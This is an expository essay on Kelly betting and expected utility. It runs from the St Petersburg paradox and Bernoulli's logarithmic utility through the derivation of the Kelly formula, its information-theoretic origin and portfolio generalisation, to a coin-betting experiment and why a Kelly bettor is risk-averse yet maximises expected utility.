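# Kelly betting and expected utility: maximising the expected logarithm of wealth

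## Money, utility and attitudes to risk

Kelly betting is a method of deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. The bettor chooses each stake to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, where wealth (or bankroll) means all the money they can stake. A Kelly bettor is cautious and sometimes refuses a bet that would bring in more money on average. Whether that caution is rational, and in what sense, depends on ideas about money and risk that are much older than the method. Several of these ideas date back to an eighteenth-century argument over the price of a coin game.

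### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The oldest way to price a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible amount of money multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bettor has $100 and can bet at even odds, winning or losing the amount staked, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the bettor stakes $10 on heads, they end with $110 with probability 0.6 and $90 with probability 0.4, so their expected wealth is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = $102. An agent that ranks gambles only by this average is an expected-money maximiser.

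The St Petersburg game shows the problem with the rule of maximising expected money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Peter throws a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first throw, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on throw n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and Paul then gets 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value. The number of possible throws has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, and someone who maximised expected money would refuse to sell Paul's place in the game for any finite sum. Yet Paul has a three in four chance of winning two ducats or less.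 Nicolaus thought any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty. In a modern version the prizes start at $2. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25 to play this version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that many commentators agree.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that nobody could honestly offer the game, since no bank could cover the prizes. This doesn't help much, because the expected value is still infinite if Paul thinks there is any chance, however small, that the promise is good. The objection to expected value doesn't depend on infinite prizes anyway.

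### Bernoulli's answer of 1738

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954), Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, argued that the worth of a gain depends on the wealth it is added to. In his example, a very poor man comes by a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If so, no rule based only on the sums and their probabilities can price the ticket for everyone.

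Bernoulli got from this to a formula by making one assumption, that a small gain raises utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the wealth already held. In symbols, du = b·dw/w, where w is wealth, u is utility and b is a constant. Adding up these small increases from a starting wealth w₀ gives the logarithmic formula u = b·ln(w/w₀). Doubling one's wealth therefore adds as much utility for a pauper as for a magnate, while one extra ducat adds about a hundred times as much for someone with 100 ducats as for someone with 10,000.

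Bernoulli's case for the assumption is weak. He compares a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has 100,000 half-ducats and proportionally less income, and infers that a ducat means as much to the richer man as a half-ducat does to the poorer. This comes close to assuming that only proportions matter, which is what he needed to establish. He also admits exceptions, such as a prisoner with 2,000 ducats who needs exactly 2,000 more to buy his freedom. His idea of wealth is also much broader than a Kelly bettor's bankroll, because it includes far more than money. By his reckoning, a beggar who would give up begging for no less than 100 ducats has a wealth of 100 ducats.

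Still, the formula gives sensible prices. Paul's seat in the St Petersburg game is worth two ducats to him if he owns nothing, about three if he owns ten, about four if he owns a hundred and about six if he owns a thousand. The formula also explains why people buy and sell insurance. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant has goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles in Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximised expected money would never buy it. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with the same utility should sell it if he has more than about 14,243 rubles.

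Before Bernoulli, Cramer had suggested that the satisfaction from a sum of money might grow with its square root. He applied this to the winnings alone, leaving out Paul's other wealth. The St Petersburg game then has an expected utility of about 1.71, which makes it worth about 2.9 ducats, the sum whose square root is 1.71. Neither man had an argument that ruled out other curves, and if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected utility is infinite under either curve. A Kelly bettor uses Bernoulli's curve, and a 2011 collection, *The Kelly Capital Growth Investment Criterion*, includes Bernoulli's paper as its second chapter.

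### Expected utility and the axioms behind it

In modern terms, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. Maximising expected money is the special case in which utility is linear in wealth, u(w) = w. People often misunderstand the word "utility" because utilitarian philosophers long used it for pleasure or welfare. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reserves it for how much the agent wants an outcome, whether the motive is a craving or a moral commitment, which is the sense that matters for betting.

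Why should anyone care about the average of these numbers? Bernoulli simply laid the rule down. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to derive it. They began with an agent's preferences between gambles and imposed four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
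- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then there is some mix of chances of A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both become part of a larger gamble that gives, with the same probability in each case, the same third thing instead.

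The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every utility, changes no choice. (So the base of the logarithm makes no difference to a Kelly bettor.)

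The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will make choices that are bad by its own standards. Suppose an agent violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, leaving it with C again and three pennies poorer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent that foresees all the offers can stop partway, but that a cleverer series of offers catches even an agent with foresight.

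Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not specify the utility function, which is the crucial gap for Kelly betting. If $50 has a utility of 0 and $150 a utility of 1, an agent's utility for $100 is the chance of $150, with $50 otherwise, that it would value exactly as much as a sure $100. That chance is 50% for an agent that maximises expected money, about 57% for one with square-root utility, and about 63% for one with log utility. All three obey the axioms, so the theorem does not count against any of them, even when they choose differently. For example, if each has $100 and can either stake exactly $50 on the 60% coin or not bet, the square-root agent bets and the log agent declines.

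### Concave utility and the price of risk

A utility function is concave when its graph bends downwards, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with such a function is risk-averse about money, meaning that it prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same expected payout. For example, if an agent with $100 has equal chances of winning and losing $50, the possible loss outweighs the possible gain because losing $50 would reduce its utility by more than winning $50 would increase it.

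To say how much it outweighs it, economists use the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most the agent would forgo to be rid of the risk. Here is a 50-50 gamble that leaves an agent with either $50 or $150, under three utility functions:

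| Utility function | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w | 100 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| Square root, √w | 9.659 | $93.30 | $6.70 |
| Logarithm, ln w | 4.4613 | $86.60 | $13.40 |

The last row gives the sum whose logarithm is 4.4613, the average of ln 50 and ln 150. That sum is √(50 × 150), the geometric mean of the two outcomes. Bernoulli used the same example, with two players who have 100 ducats each and stake half their fortunes on a fair game. In expected utility, each is worse off by the equivalent of more than thirteen ducats, which Bernoulli called "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether".

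*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that, intuitively, the declining value of extra money has nothing to do with risk. Someone might love gambling and still care less about the second million than the first, while someone else might value every penny equally and hate uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility curve doesn't separate how much people value extra money from how they feel about risk, because all the evidence for it comes from choices between gambles.

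The shape of a utility function cannot explain some caution about risk. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is identical except that those 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize. Since the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice, independence requires people to choose the same way both times. No utility function for money, whatever its shape, produces this pattern. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is irrational.

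### Measuring risk aversion

How bent is a given curve at a given level of wealth? The second derivative u″ alone is no use as a measure, since doubling every utility would double it without changing any choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave their names to a measure that avoids this by dividing by the slope u′. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit Pratt with showing that it captures aversion to risk at a particular level of wealth. This is absolute risk aversion:

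A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, connected the measure to the risk premium. For a small gamble with no expected gain or loss, a Taylor expansion makes the premium roughly half the variance of the gamble times A(w). Log utility has A(w) = 1/w, so doubling an agent's wealth roughly halves the premium for the same dollar gamble. For example, an even chance of winning or losing $50 has a variance of 2,500. At a wealth of $100, the approximate premium is $12.50 and the true premium is $13.40. At $200, they are $6.25 and $6.35.

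Pratt also considered risks as a proportion of total assets, which is the natural way to think about a bettor who stakes a share of its bankroll. The matching measure is relative risk aversion:

R(w) = w·A(w) = −w·u″(w) / u′(w)

For log utility, R(w) is 1 at every level of wealth. A log agent facing an even chance of gaining or losing half its wealth would give up to 13.4% of that wealth to avoid the gamble, whether it owns $100 or $1 million.

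Power utility is the family of all utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. Writing γ for the constant:

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(w) = ln w if γ = 1

Differentiating gives u′(w) = w^(−γ) and u″(w) = −γ·w^(−γ−1), so R(w) = γ at every level of wealth. Linear utility has γ = 0 and square-root utility has γ = ½. The logarithm is the limiting case at γ = 1. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) from the power formula changes no choice, and the result approaches ln w as γ approaches 1. Because γ has no upper limit, other members of the family imply much more caution than log utility. At γ = 2, where utility is −1/w, the gamble between $50 and $150 is worth only $75.

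## The Kelly rule and the bet it recommends

Most of the gambles so far had a fixed stake, so the agent could only accept or decline them. A Kelly bettor usually chooses what share of their wealth to stake, sees the result, and bets again with whatever they now have.

### Deriving the formula

Take a bet that either pays a fixed profit on each dollar staked or loses the whole stake. Four symbols describe it:

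- p is the probability of winning.
- q is the probability of losing, which equals 1 − p.
- b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. At even odds b = 1, and at odds of 5 to 1 b = 5.
- f is the stake fraction, the share of current wealth that the bettor puts on the bet.

A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the bettor starts with V₀ and stakes the same fraction every time, their wealth after W wins and L losses is

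V = V₀ · (1 + bf)^W · (1 − f)^L

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(V/V₀) = W·ln(1 + bf) + L·ln(1 − f)

So each win adds ln(1 + bf) to the logarithm of wealth, and each loss adds the negative number ln(1 − f). Weighting these two amounts by their probabilities gives the expected change per bet, which is the growth rate:

g(f) = p·ln(1 + bf) + q·ln(1 − f)

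By the law of large numbers, the share of bets the bettor wins gets close to p over a long series, so the average change in log wealth gets close to g(f).

The Kelly rule is to choose the f that makes g(f) as large as possible. The slope of g is

g′(f) = bp/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f)

At the peak the slope is zero, so bp(1 − f) = q(1 + bf). Multiplying out and using p + q = 1 leaves bp − q = bf, and therefore

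f = (bp − q)/b

The second derivative of g is negative at every stake, so g has only one peak and this is it.

The numerator, bp − q, is the expected profit on a one-dollar bet, which gamblers call the edge. *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn's Stanford University web tutorial, therefore gives the formula as edge divided by odds. The slope of g at f = 0 equals the edge, so if the edge is positive, a small enough stake increases the growth rate. If the edge is zero or negative, the bettor should stake nothing.

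Dividing the edge by the odds can change the stake a lot. In one of Lynn's examples, a loaded die shows six 20% of the time and a bet on six pays 5 to 1. The edge is 5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same as on a 60% coin at even odds. But the Kelly stake is only 4% of wealth on the die, compared with 20% on the coin, because the bet on the die loses much more often. A bettor who staked 20% on every roll of the die would typically lose about 3.9% of their wealth per roll, despite the edge.

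### The 60% coin

For the bettor with $100 and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, p = 0.6, q = 0.4 and b = 1, so f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. They stake $20 on the first flip. If they win, they have $120 and stake $24 next; if they lose, they have $80 and stake $16. The growth rate is 0.6·ln 1.2 + 0.4·ln 0.8, or about 0.0201 per bet. Here is how other stakes compare over 100 flips:

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails | Expected wealth after 100 flips |
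|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $78 | $219,976 |
| 100% | −∞ | $0 | $8.3 billion |

The row for 40% is probably the most surprising, because the growth rate is slightly negative even though every bet is favourable and raises expected wealth by 8%. Five flips produce three heads and two tails on average. Each head multiplies wealth by 1.4 and each tail by 0.6, so three heads and two tails multiply it by 1.4³ × 0.6², or about 0.988, a loss of just over 1%. With a 20% stake, the same five flips multiply wealth by about 1.106. The growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, and any larger stake typically shrinks the bettor's wealth.

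The last column rises with the stake because a few very lucky runs dominate the average. A bettor who stakes everything ends with nothing unless all 100 flips land heads, which has a chance of less than one in 10²². An expected-money maximiser would take this bet anyway. The growth rate changes slowly near its peak, so half the Kelly stake still gives about three quarters of the maximum. This is one reason many bettors stake less than the formula recommends.

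### Kelly's gambler with a private wire

John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, studied gambling to answer a question raised by Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and had proved that a sender who encodes messages suitably can transmit at that rate with as few errors as they like. Kelly asked what the rate means when nobody is encoding anything, as with radar. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wrote that engineers had already designed radar detectors to maximise the rate without a justification.

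One option was to assign a cost to every possible error, using von Neumann's utility theory. Kelly rejected this as too general to shed light on communication in particular. The costs would depend on things outside the channel, so the average cost would not match Shannon's rate. He looked instead for a real situation in which someone profits from a noisy signal, and settled on a gambler. (Course slides from Stony Brook University give the paper's original title as "Information Theory and Gambling".)

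Kelly's gambler has a private wire that brings the results of baseball games before others know them. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything each time, doubling their wealth with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything each time still maximises expected money, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of their wealth each time and looked for the fraction that gives the highest growth rate. If p is the probability that the wire is right (Kelly used p for the probability that it is wrong), that fraction is p − q, as in the formula above.

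Putting this stake back into the growth rate, and using logarithms to base 2, gives

G = 1 + p·log₂ p + q·log₂ q

This equals Shannon's rate of transmission for the wire, in bits per game. A perfect wire carries one bit per game, and the gambler's wealth doubles each game. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, so the gambler should not bet. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, a growth rate of 0.0201 in natural logarithms, so the gambler's wealth typically doubles about once every 34 games.

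Kelly accepted that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. But he said his rule had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. He used the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers applies to it. He illustrated this with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. The gambler's winnings add up rather than compound, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected profit. The Kelly rule therefore applies only to bettors who can reinvest their winnings and vary the size of their bets.

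Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also stake fixed fractions of their wealth. Breiman later proved long-run results for a broader class of strategies.

### Horse races and proportional betting

Kelly next allowed any number of outcomes, as in a horse race. Let pₛ be the probability that horse s wins, aₛ the share of wealth that the bettor puts on it, and αₛ the amount the track pays per dollar if it wins, including the original dollar. Suppose first that the track keeps none of the money for itself. The values of 1/αₛ then add up to 1, and a bettor who spreads money over the horses in proportion to 1/αₛ gets it all back whichever horse wins. Since this is as good as holding cash, there is no loss in assuming that the bettor puts all their wealth on the race. Their growth rate is

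G = Σ pₛ · ln(aₛαₛ)

Which shares are best? Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, gives a short proof by splitting this sum into three parts:

G = Σ pₛ·ln αₛ − Σ pₛ·ln(1/pₛ) − Σ pₛ·ln(pₛ/aₛ)

The first part depends on the odds and the probabilities. The second is the entropy of the race, a measure of how uncertain the result is. Only the third part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the bets. It measures how far the bettor's shares are from the probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when aₛ = pₛ for every horse. So the best strategy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning. Kelly noted the surprising consequence that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

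Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning, and the track pays $4, $4 and $2 per dollar bet. A bettor with $100 puts $50, $30 and $20 on them and ends up with $200, $120 or $40, depending on which wins. Each dollar on the third horse returns only 40 cents on average, but betting on it is a way of holding money back. A bettor who kept $40 in cash, put $40 on the first horse and $20 on the second, and ignored the third would end up with the same amounts.

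The coin fits the same pattern, since putting $60 on heads and $40 on tails leaves the bettor with $120 or $80, just as staking $20 on heads does. ERCIM News' *Optimal Gambling Strategies When Testing by Betting* describes this equivalence as part of a statistical method. If a coin is fair, nobody can expect to make money by betting on it at even odds. A statistician who suspects that it is biased can bet against its being fair, using the Kelly rule to make their wealth grow fastest if they are right.

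The odds in a race like this don't affect the bets, but they do affect the profit. Odds of $4, $4 and $2 imply chances of 25%, 25% and 50%. Stiffelman shows that the growth rate is the divergence of these implied chances from the true ones, minus the divergence of the bettor's shares from the true ones. A bettor who splits their money in proportion to the implied chances gets it back every time. The growth rate is positive only if the bettor's shares are closer to the true chances than the implied chances are.

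This also extends Kelly's result about the wire. If the odds match the true probabilities, a bettor with no inside information can't grow their wealth. With a wire, their maximum growth rate equals the information rate, which is the uncertainty about the winner before the message arrives minus the average uncertainty after it. If the odds are wrong, the bettor can profit without a wire, and a wire raises their maximum growth rate by the same amount.

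Real tracks keep a share of the money, so spreading bets over all the horses loses money and the bettor has to hold cash instead. In Kelly's procedure for this case, the bettor ranks the horses by expected return per dollar, works out how many of the top horses to back, and calculates how much cash to hold back.

Suppose the track cuts the second horse's payout from $4 to $3. Each dollar on that horse now returns 90 cents on average, so an expected-money maximiser would not bet on it. Under Kelly's procedure, the bettor holds $48 in cash, puts $38 on the first horse and still puts $14 on the second. The second bet pays out only when the first one loses, so it acts as insurance. Bernoulli's merchant had the same reason for paying more than the expected loss to insure his goods.

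### The general form of the rule

Shannon showed Kelly's paper to the mathematician Edward Thorp, who, according to Stiffelman, applied it first to blackjack and then to the stock market. The formula (bp − q)/b is not much help with shares because it covers one bet at a time, with two possible results, one of which is the loss of the whole stake. Thorp (2011), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, defines the criterion as maximising expected log wealth, without using the formula.

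Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, write this out for any set of bets. The bettor divides their wealth into shares b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, which add up to 1. (These are shares of wealth, not the odds b used above.) Each dollar in bet i turns into rᵢ dollars, where rᵢ is random, and the last "bet" is cash, which always returns exactly one dollar. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by the sum of these shares times their returns, so the problem is to

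maximise E[ln(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ)]

The coin and the horse race are special cases. In a horse race only one bet pays out, so the sum inside the logarithm has a single nonzero term, and Stiffelman's three-part split works. In a portfolio many assets pay something at the same time, so the logarithm of the sum doesn't split this way, and in general no simple formula gives the best shares.

Suppose a bettor can stake money on two 60% coins that land at the same moment. Applying the formula to each coin separately gives a stake of 20% on each. But if the coins are independent, the best stakes are about 19.2% on each, because the bettor can't adjust the second stake after seeing the first result. If the coins always land the same way, they are equivalent to a single coin, and the bettor should stake 10% on each. The best stakes therefore depend on how the bets are related, which the formula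 doesn't take into account.

The general problem is still manageable because the expected logarithm is a concave function of the shares of wealth placed on each bet, so a computer can climb towards the maximum without getting stuck on a lower peak. Busseti and colleagues point out that standard software solves the problem directly when the number of outcomes is finite. When it is infinite, as in most models of stock prices, a slower method works from random samples of the returns. They also prove that it is still optimal to hold only cash if and only if no bet has a positive expected profit.

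### People betting on a 60% coin

For a coin, Kelly's rule is simple enough that someone might arrive at something close to it without knowing the theory. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested this by giving 61 people $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Their written instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could stake any part of their balance on heads or tails at even odds, and would receive a cheque for whatever they had at the end. They knew there was a maximum payout, but would learn that it was $250 only if they placed a bet that could take them to it.

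The players did badly. Of the 61, 28% went bust (defined as finishing with less than $2), 21% reached the maximum (in practice, at least $200), and the remaining 51% finished with an average of $75. The average payout overall was $91. A third finished with less than they started with. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of their balance on heads for 300 flips reached the maximum about 95% of the time.

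The average stake was 15% of a player's balance, which is quite sensible for a game with a cap. But players varied their stakes widely. Eighteen of them staked their whole balance on a single flip. Some raised their stakes after losing, and others made small bets of a constant size. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and 48% did so more than five times. Only five players had heard of the Kelly rule. It doesn't seem to have helped two of them, since one barely doubled the $25 and the other roughly broke even.

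Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, argues that staking more than 20% of the balance is not necessarily a mistake for someone with log utility, because the balance is not all the money they have. Suppose a player has $25 in the game, $1,000 in the bank and one flip left. Twenty per cent of their total wealth is $205, so they should stake the full $25. The argument for staking everything is weaker earlier in the game, because going bust also means losing the chance to bet on later flips.

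Whatever their outside wealth, players who prefer more money to less should bet on heads, because for any stake it gives a better chance of winning the same amount. Some players might have doubted that the coin was biased, though 75% of those who answered a question about this afterwards said they believed it was. The 13 players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a string of heads, which looks more like the gambler's fallacy than a considered doubt about the coin.

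The comparison with 300 flips is somewhat unfair to the players, who made about 119 flips each (7,253 in total), partly because some went bust or reached the cap early. The smaller number of flips doesn't account for the poor results, though, since the best possible strategy earns about $205 on average in 119 flips.

### The best strategy under a cap

That $205 comes from *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an online analysis that solves the game exactly for a player who knows about the $250 cap and wants to maximise expected money. The method is dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end. Let V(w, n) be the average payout from the best possible play when the player has w dollars and n flips left. With no flips left, V(w, 0) = w. For every earlier position,

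V(w, n) = the largest value, over all stakes x, of 0.6·V(w + x, n − 1) + 0.4·V(w − x, n − 1)

where any balance above $250 counts as $250. The computer first works out the best stake for every balance with one flip left. It then uses those results to find the best stakes with two flips left, and so on back to the start.

For the first bet from a balance of $25, the best stake in whole dollars depends heavily on the number of flips left:

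| Flips left | Best first stake | Share of the $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $25 | 100% |
| 10 | $14 | 56% |
| 50 | $6 | 24% |
| 100 | $4 | 16% |
| 150 | $3 | 12% |

With up to three flips left, a player with $25 can't reach the $250 cap, since three wins in a row would bring the total to only $200. The player therefore maximises expected money by staking everything. With more flips, a very lucky run could pass $250, but anything above that is worth nothing to the player, and going bust early loses a good chance of reaching it. With 150 flips left, the best first stake is smaller than the $5 that the Kelly rule gives.

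The cap has an even stronger effect when the player is close to it. For a player with $240, the Kelly stake would be $48, but a win can add only $10 to the payout, so any stake above $10 adds risk for no reward. If many flips remain, the player should stake less than $10 and approach the cap gradually. This applies to someone with log utility too, since they also get nothing from winnings above the cap.

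Without a cap, the number of flips doesn't affect the best stake for a player with log utility and no other wealth. Each flip adds its own term to expected log wealth, so a 20% stake is best whether there is one flip left or 300. But the number of flips does matter if the player has some other aim. In a puzzle column in Communications of the ACM, a gambler wants to double their money within a few rounds. The column's solution is to bet more when few rounds remain and stop once they reach the target.

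Over the full 300 flips, the best strategy for expected money earns $246.61 on average. The Kelly rule, which stakes 20% until reaching the cap, averaged about $236 in 5,000 simulated games, only about $10 less. The gap is much wider in shorter games. With 23 flips, the best strategy earns about $94 on average and the Kelly rule about $59. Among strategies that stake a constant fraction for 300 flips, the best in the simulations staked around 12%.

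Without Haghani and Dewey's cap, the game would have been worth far more. Someone who staked 20% of their balance on each of 300 flips would have had an expected final balance of about $3.2 million, but a median of only $10,504. For a player with log utility and no other wealth, $10,504 is also the certainty equivalent of the game.

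## Why a Kelly bettor is risk-averse and still maximises expected utility

A player who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth values the uncapped game at $10,504, a tiny fraction of its average payout. They are still maximising expected utility, because their utility is the logarithm of their wealth rather than the wealth itself.

### The argument and its premises

The claim that a Kelly bettor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, despite being risk-averse, rests on these premises:

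- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are compatible with any increasing utility function of money.
- The logarithm is an increasing function of money.
- An agent that always chooses the gamble with the highest expected log wealth obeys the axioms, provided that no outcome leaves it with nothing.
- The logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of an uncertain sum is always lower than the logarithm of its expected value.

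It follows that a Kelly bettor maximises expected utility, and that they prefer a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected money.

The agent obeys the axioms. Expected log wealth gives each gamble a single number, and a ranking by numbers is always complete and transitive. If B's number lies between A's and C's, some mix of A and C has the same number as B, which gives continuity. For independence, suppose a larger gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Its expected log wealth is p times A's plus (1 − p) times C's. Replacing A with B doesn't change C's term, so it improves the larger gamble exactly when B is better than A.

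A Kelly bettor is risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about utility. For example, a Kelly bettor with $100 is indifferent between keeping it and flipping a fair coin that leaves them with either $200 or $50. Doubling their wealth adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm and halving it subtracts 0.693, so the flip doesn't change their expected utility. They therefore wouldn't pay anything to play, even though the flip raises their expected wealth to $125.

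Is this too easy? In the discussion below Abram Demski's essay *Weird Things About Money*, a commenter objects that anyone can construct a utility function to fit a given behaviour, so the fit doesn't say much. Demski concedes that he is constructing the function to get the result. But the fit does say something, because some patterns of choice fit no utility function of money at all, as Allais's tickets showed. (Demski himself understates this. He writes that the axioms rule out only extreme attitudes to risk, where a gamble between two prizes is worth more than the better prize or less than the worse one. People who make Allais's choices break independence without valuing any gamble so strangely.)

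Demski also asks why anyone should trust the arguments for maximising expected utility if similar arguments fail for money. He answers that utility is defined as the quantity for which those arguments work. If an agent's preferences obey the axioms, money can be rescaled so that the agent maximises the expected value of the rescaled amount. For a Kelly bettor, the rescaled amount is the logarithm of wealth.

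Saying that a Kelly bettor maximises expected utility describes their choices, not their reasons. *When Harry Met Kelly*, a finance paper on approximations to the Kelly rule, treats growth of wealth and expected utility as different objectives, but notes that an investor who maximises long-term growth acts exactly like an expected utility maximiser with log utility.

### What risk costs on the 60% coin

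Suppose the bettor with $100 stakes $20 on the 60% coin. They end with $120 or $80, and their expected wealth is $104. Their expected utility is

0.6·ln 120 + 0.4·ln 80 ≈ 4.6253

The sum with this logarithm is 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about $102.03. This is the geometric mean of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the certainty equivalent of the bet. The bettor would take $103 for certain over the bet, but not $102. The other $1.97 of expected wealth is the risk premium. Here are the figures for other stakes:

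| Stake | Expected wealth | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| $10 | $102 | $101.52 | $0.48 |
| $20 | $104 | $102.03 | $1.97 |
| $30 | $106 | $101.49 | $4.51 |
| $40 | $108 | $99.76 | $8.24 |

Each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents to expected wealth. The risk premium grows roughly with the square of the stake, so doubling the stake from $10 to $20 roughly quadruples it. At $20, one more dollar would add as much to the risk premium as to expected wealth, which is why the Kelly stake is $20. A $40 stake gives the bettor lower expected utility than not betting.

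A Kelly bettor who can choose the stake may put a lot of their wealth on a bet that is only slightly favourable. In an example from *When Harry Met Kelly*, a safe investment pays 10%, while a risky one pays 25% with probability 0.4 and 1% with probability 0.6. The risky investment pays only 10.6% on average, but the Kelly investor still puts about 49% of their wealth into it, because even the worst result is a 1% gain.

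### Why small bets look almost linear

Because a Kelly bettor's relative risk aversion is always 1, they stake the same fraction of their wealth on a given bet whether they are rich or poor. Their absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, so a bet of a fixed dollar size worries them less.

A $20 bet on the 60% coin adds $4 to anyone's expected wealth. To a Kelly bettor with $50, the bet is worth minus 12 cents, so they would decline it. It is worth $2.03 to a Kelly bettor with $100, $3.81 to one with $1,000 and $3.98 to one with $10,000. The bettor with $10,000 values the bet at almost the same amount as someone who maximises expected money.

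Demski concludes that Kelly bettors behave more and more like expected-money maximisers as they get richer, which is true for bets that stay the same size. But rich people can usually make bigger bets, and a Kelly bettor with $10,000 is exactly as cautious about staking $2,000 as one with $100 is about staking $20.

### Selling insurance to a Kelly bettor

Demski's essay also considers an objection to risk aversion itself. A risk-averse agent will pay more than the expected loss to remove a risk, so a risk-neutral agent can profit by selling it insurance. If risk-averse agents keep losing money to risk-neutral ones this way, perhaps risk aversion is a weakness that a market would eventually eliminate.

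The bettor with $100 does seem to have this weakness. Suppose they have staked $20 and the coin is in the air. An expected-money maximiser offers $103 for all the money the bettor will have when it lands. The bettor accepts because the position is worth only $102.03 to them. The buyer makes $1 on average.

A commenter on the essay replies that this isn't a money pump, because nobody can repeat it indefinitely, and calls it "simply a price you pay for stability". To pump the bettor, the buyer would have to sell the position back for more than $103, but the bettor won't pay more than $102.03 for it. A Kelly bettor only accepts trades that raise their expected utility, so no series of trades can bring them back to where they started with less money.

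*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a related point about money pumps. They are supposed to show that the agent ends up with something worse when it could have had something better for certain, and the lost pennies are not important in themselves. The bettor who sells for $103 hasn't given up something certain to be better. Selling leaves them $23 better off than not selling if the coin lands tails, and $17 worse off if it lands heads.

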